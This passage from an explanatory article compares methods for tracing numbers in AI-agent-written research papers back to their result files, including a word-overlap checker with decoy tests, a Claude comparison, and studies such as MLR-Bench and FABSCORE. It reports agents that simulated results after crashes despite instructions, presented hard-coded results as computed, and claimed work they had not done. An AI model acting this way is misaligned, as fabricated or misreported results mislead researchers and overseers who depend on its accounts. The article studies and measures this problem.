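The top of the fraction counts the words the context and the entry share, and the bottom lowers the score of an entry with many other words. Suppose the context is "Alder North test accuracy" and a file has an entry labelled "alder north test accuracy mean". The entry has five words and shares all four words of the context, so it scores 4/(√5 × √4), or 0.89. An entry labelled "birch north test accuracy mean" shares three words and scores 0.67. Scores in real papers are usually much lower because the context contains many more words. The checker takes the highest score among the matches and requires it to be at least 0.12.

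A good score can still be luck, for instance in a file with hundreds of similar results under similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the test with up to ten decoys, which are the same claim with a slightly different number. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.4583 itself. With ten decoys, the checker calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that score at least as high}}{11}$$

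and certifies the number only if *p* is at most 0.1. If no decoy does as well, *p* is 1/11, or 0.09. A single decoy that does as well raises it to 2/11, or 0.18, and the checker withholds its certificate.

For example, one labelled paper reported that an entropy (a measure of how strongly two halves of a quantum system are linked) rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the files match that value. The better match is 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scores 0.38 because the paper's sentence uses most of the words in that label. None of the decoys scores as high, so the checker certifies the number. The annotator also judged it traceable.

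Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its methods. This value matches 24 entries, so a simple search would accept it. The best match is a setting in a configuration file, chosen before the experiment ran. It scores 0.11, which is just below the threshold, so the checker finds no source for the number. A score of 0.12 would have met the threshold. The annotator labelled the number "wrong source".

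The Alder example also shows a weakness in the formula, which gives the method's name no more weight than the word "test". If a paper credited Alder with 68.9 and the files had that value only for Birch, the Birch entry would still score 0.61. The decoys would help only if the files had similar results close to 68.9. In practice, though, the word score alone rejected 45 of the 53 unsupported numbers in the labelled sample.

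### What the checker accepted and what it missed

With both tests, the checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and the annotators had judged 78 of those traceable (92 per cent, with a plausible range of 84 to 97 per cent). Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labelling anything and set some submissions aside for a final test, in which 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

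However, the checker certifies only about 23 per cent of the numbers in a typical paper. Of the 126 labelled numbers it didn't certify, 80 were traceable, so treating a missing certificate as a sign of error would be wrong more often than right. The checker missed some traceable numbers because the sentence reported several results at once and the extra words lowered the score. It missed others because a line with a vague label scored higher than the correct entry.

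The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the context and the same three matches the annotators had seen. The table compares the two methods on 129 numbers not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

| | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of all traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Both agree | 52 | 51 | 54% |

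Claude found nearly all the traceable numbers. But across the full labelled sample it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. All 19 were misattributed. Claude seems to have had the same difficulty with near matches as the cardiology checker.

Claude accepted almost three times as many wrong numbers as the checker, but it also accepted far more right ones, so its approval is no less reliable. About 11 per cent of the numbers that each method accepted in the table were wrong. The difference matters more to someone who wants to clear a whole paper, because Claude would leave less to check by hand but let more of the misattributed numbers through. A number that both methods accept is very likely to be traceable, and a person could start by checking the numbers that only Claude accepts, one in five of which were wrong.

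Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions. On average, it certified 76 per cent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 8 to 17 per cent for each of the other seven agents. They conclude that the two OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable. They argue that the checker works equally well on every agent's files, since it found about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents.

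That argument is weak. The researchers drew about 40 per cent of the labelled numbers in each paper from those the checker had already certified, which would bring the rates for different agents closer together. And a checker that finds only half of the traceable numbers can't correctly certify 76 per cent of a paper. It must work better on some agents' files than on others, perhaps because some agents label their results more clearly. The gap is large enough that the OpenAI agents probably do report more carefully, but the percentages aren't a fair measure of how much. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers are in the comparison, because the checker couldn't process many of the larger submissions.

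*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a different checker, which requires a number in a row that cites a particular log to appear in that log. It also catches a fall that an agent reports as a rise, and an average paired with another run's margin of error. In a test on 16 small projects, the checker blocked five of the seven that had defects. One of the five was blocked by luck, because the rules flagged rescaled units and would have done so even without the actual error, a sales total of 720.591 instead of 720.587.

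The rules also blocked two of the nine sound projects. In one, the report listed a result as "1.4598 percentage points below" another, while the log had −1.4598. In the other, the report gave a range that the agent had correctly calculated from logged figures but never logged. A rule that requires an exact log entry will also reject correct calculations such as Alder's 2.4-point lead over Birch.

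### The 80 per cent in MLR-Bench

An earlier and better-known figure seems to conflict with this. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80 per cent of cases. That figure comes from ten of the benchmark's 201 research tasks, all run by one agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AI judge found that eight of the ten relied on made-up or placeholder data. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

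The logs show that when the agent's code crashed or software was missing, it often generated simulated results and carried on, despite instructions not to fabricate anything. Human reviewers, who mostly read the papers, caught some of these cases because the results looked odd. One objected that random guessing should score close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. The AI judge, which also read the code, found more cases.

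The two findings are compatible because they count different things. *MLR-Bench* counts tasks in which the experiment didn't really take place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues start from numbers that lack support and check whether they appear elsewhere in the files. If an agent simulates a score of 71.3, saves it under the right label and reports it accurately, *MLR-Bench* counts a fabrication, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues' provenance checker can certify the number. The researchers warn that their checker traces where a number came from and doesn't test whether the experiment behind it was sound.

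*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues), led by the same researcher as *MLR-Bench*, lets us compare the two kinds of error in one set of papers. The study used a coding agent to examine 6,978 results from 144 AI-written papers by reading the code and running it where necessary. Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that the agent had reported in a sample of 30 papers.

| Verdict | All 144 papers | 30 papers by the *MLR-Bench* agent |
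|---|---|---|
| Verified | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| Could not be checked | 28.8% | 7.4% |
| The data weren't what the paper described | 1.4% | 13.6% |
| The experiment wasn't what the paper described | 16.8% | 34.5% |
| The number didn't match the result | 3.0% | 2.8% |

For the *MLR-Bench* agent, the data or the experiment was wrong for 48 per cent of the results, while the number failed to match for under 3 per cent. The second figure would include misattributed numbers as well as altered and invented ones. It is probably too low, because a result with several faults is counted only under the earliest. If the agent simulated an experiment and then copied the wrong number from it, only the simulation is counted. Even so, the main problem with these papers was what the agents had run, which careful copying wouldn't have fixed.

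The agents in *Into the Unknown* seem to have simulated results less often. Its judge found hard-coded results presented as computed in only two of the 135 submissions. These agents were more than a year newer and received detailed integrity rules beforehand, and either could help explain the difference. The tasks and judges also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that agents have stopped simulating results. Many of the newer papers still claimed work that the agents hadn't done. The share of misattributed numbers also comes from this one benchmark, and it could be quite different for agents that fail more often to run the experiment.

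The word "fabrication" hides these differences. *FABSCORE* applies it to any mismatch between a paper and its code or results, including a real number that the agent copied from the wrong run. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that automatically wrote 166 papers, uses a single audit category for results that contradict the logs, can't be traced to any file, or come from a more favourable setup than the paper describes. A high count in such a category doesn't show whether the agent invented its numbers or mixed them up.

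Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into their papers directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) also proposes storing a link from each claim to its evidence, so that a reviewer could list every claim that conflicts with the logs. Either step should make it harder to report a baseline's fidelity as the new method's, but an agent that had simulated its results could insert and link those in the same way.
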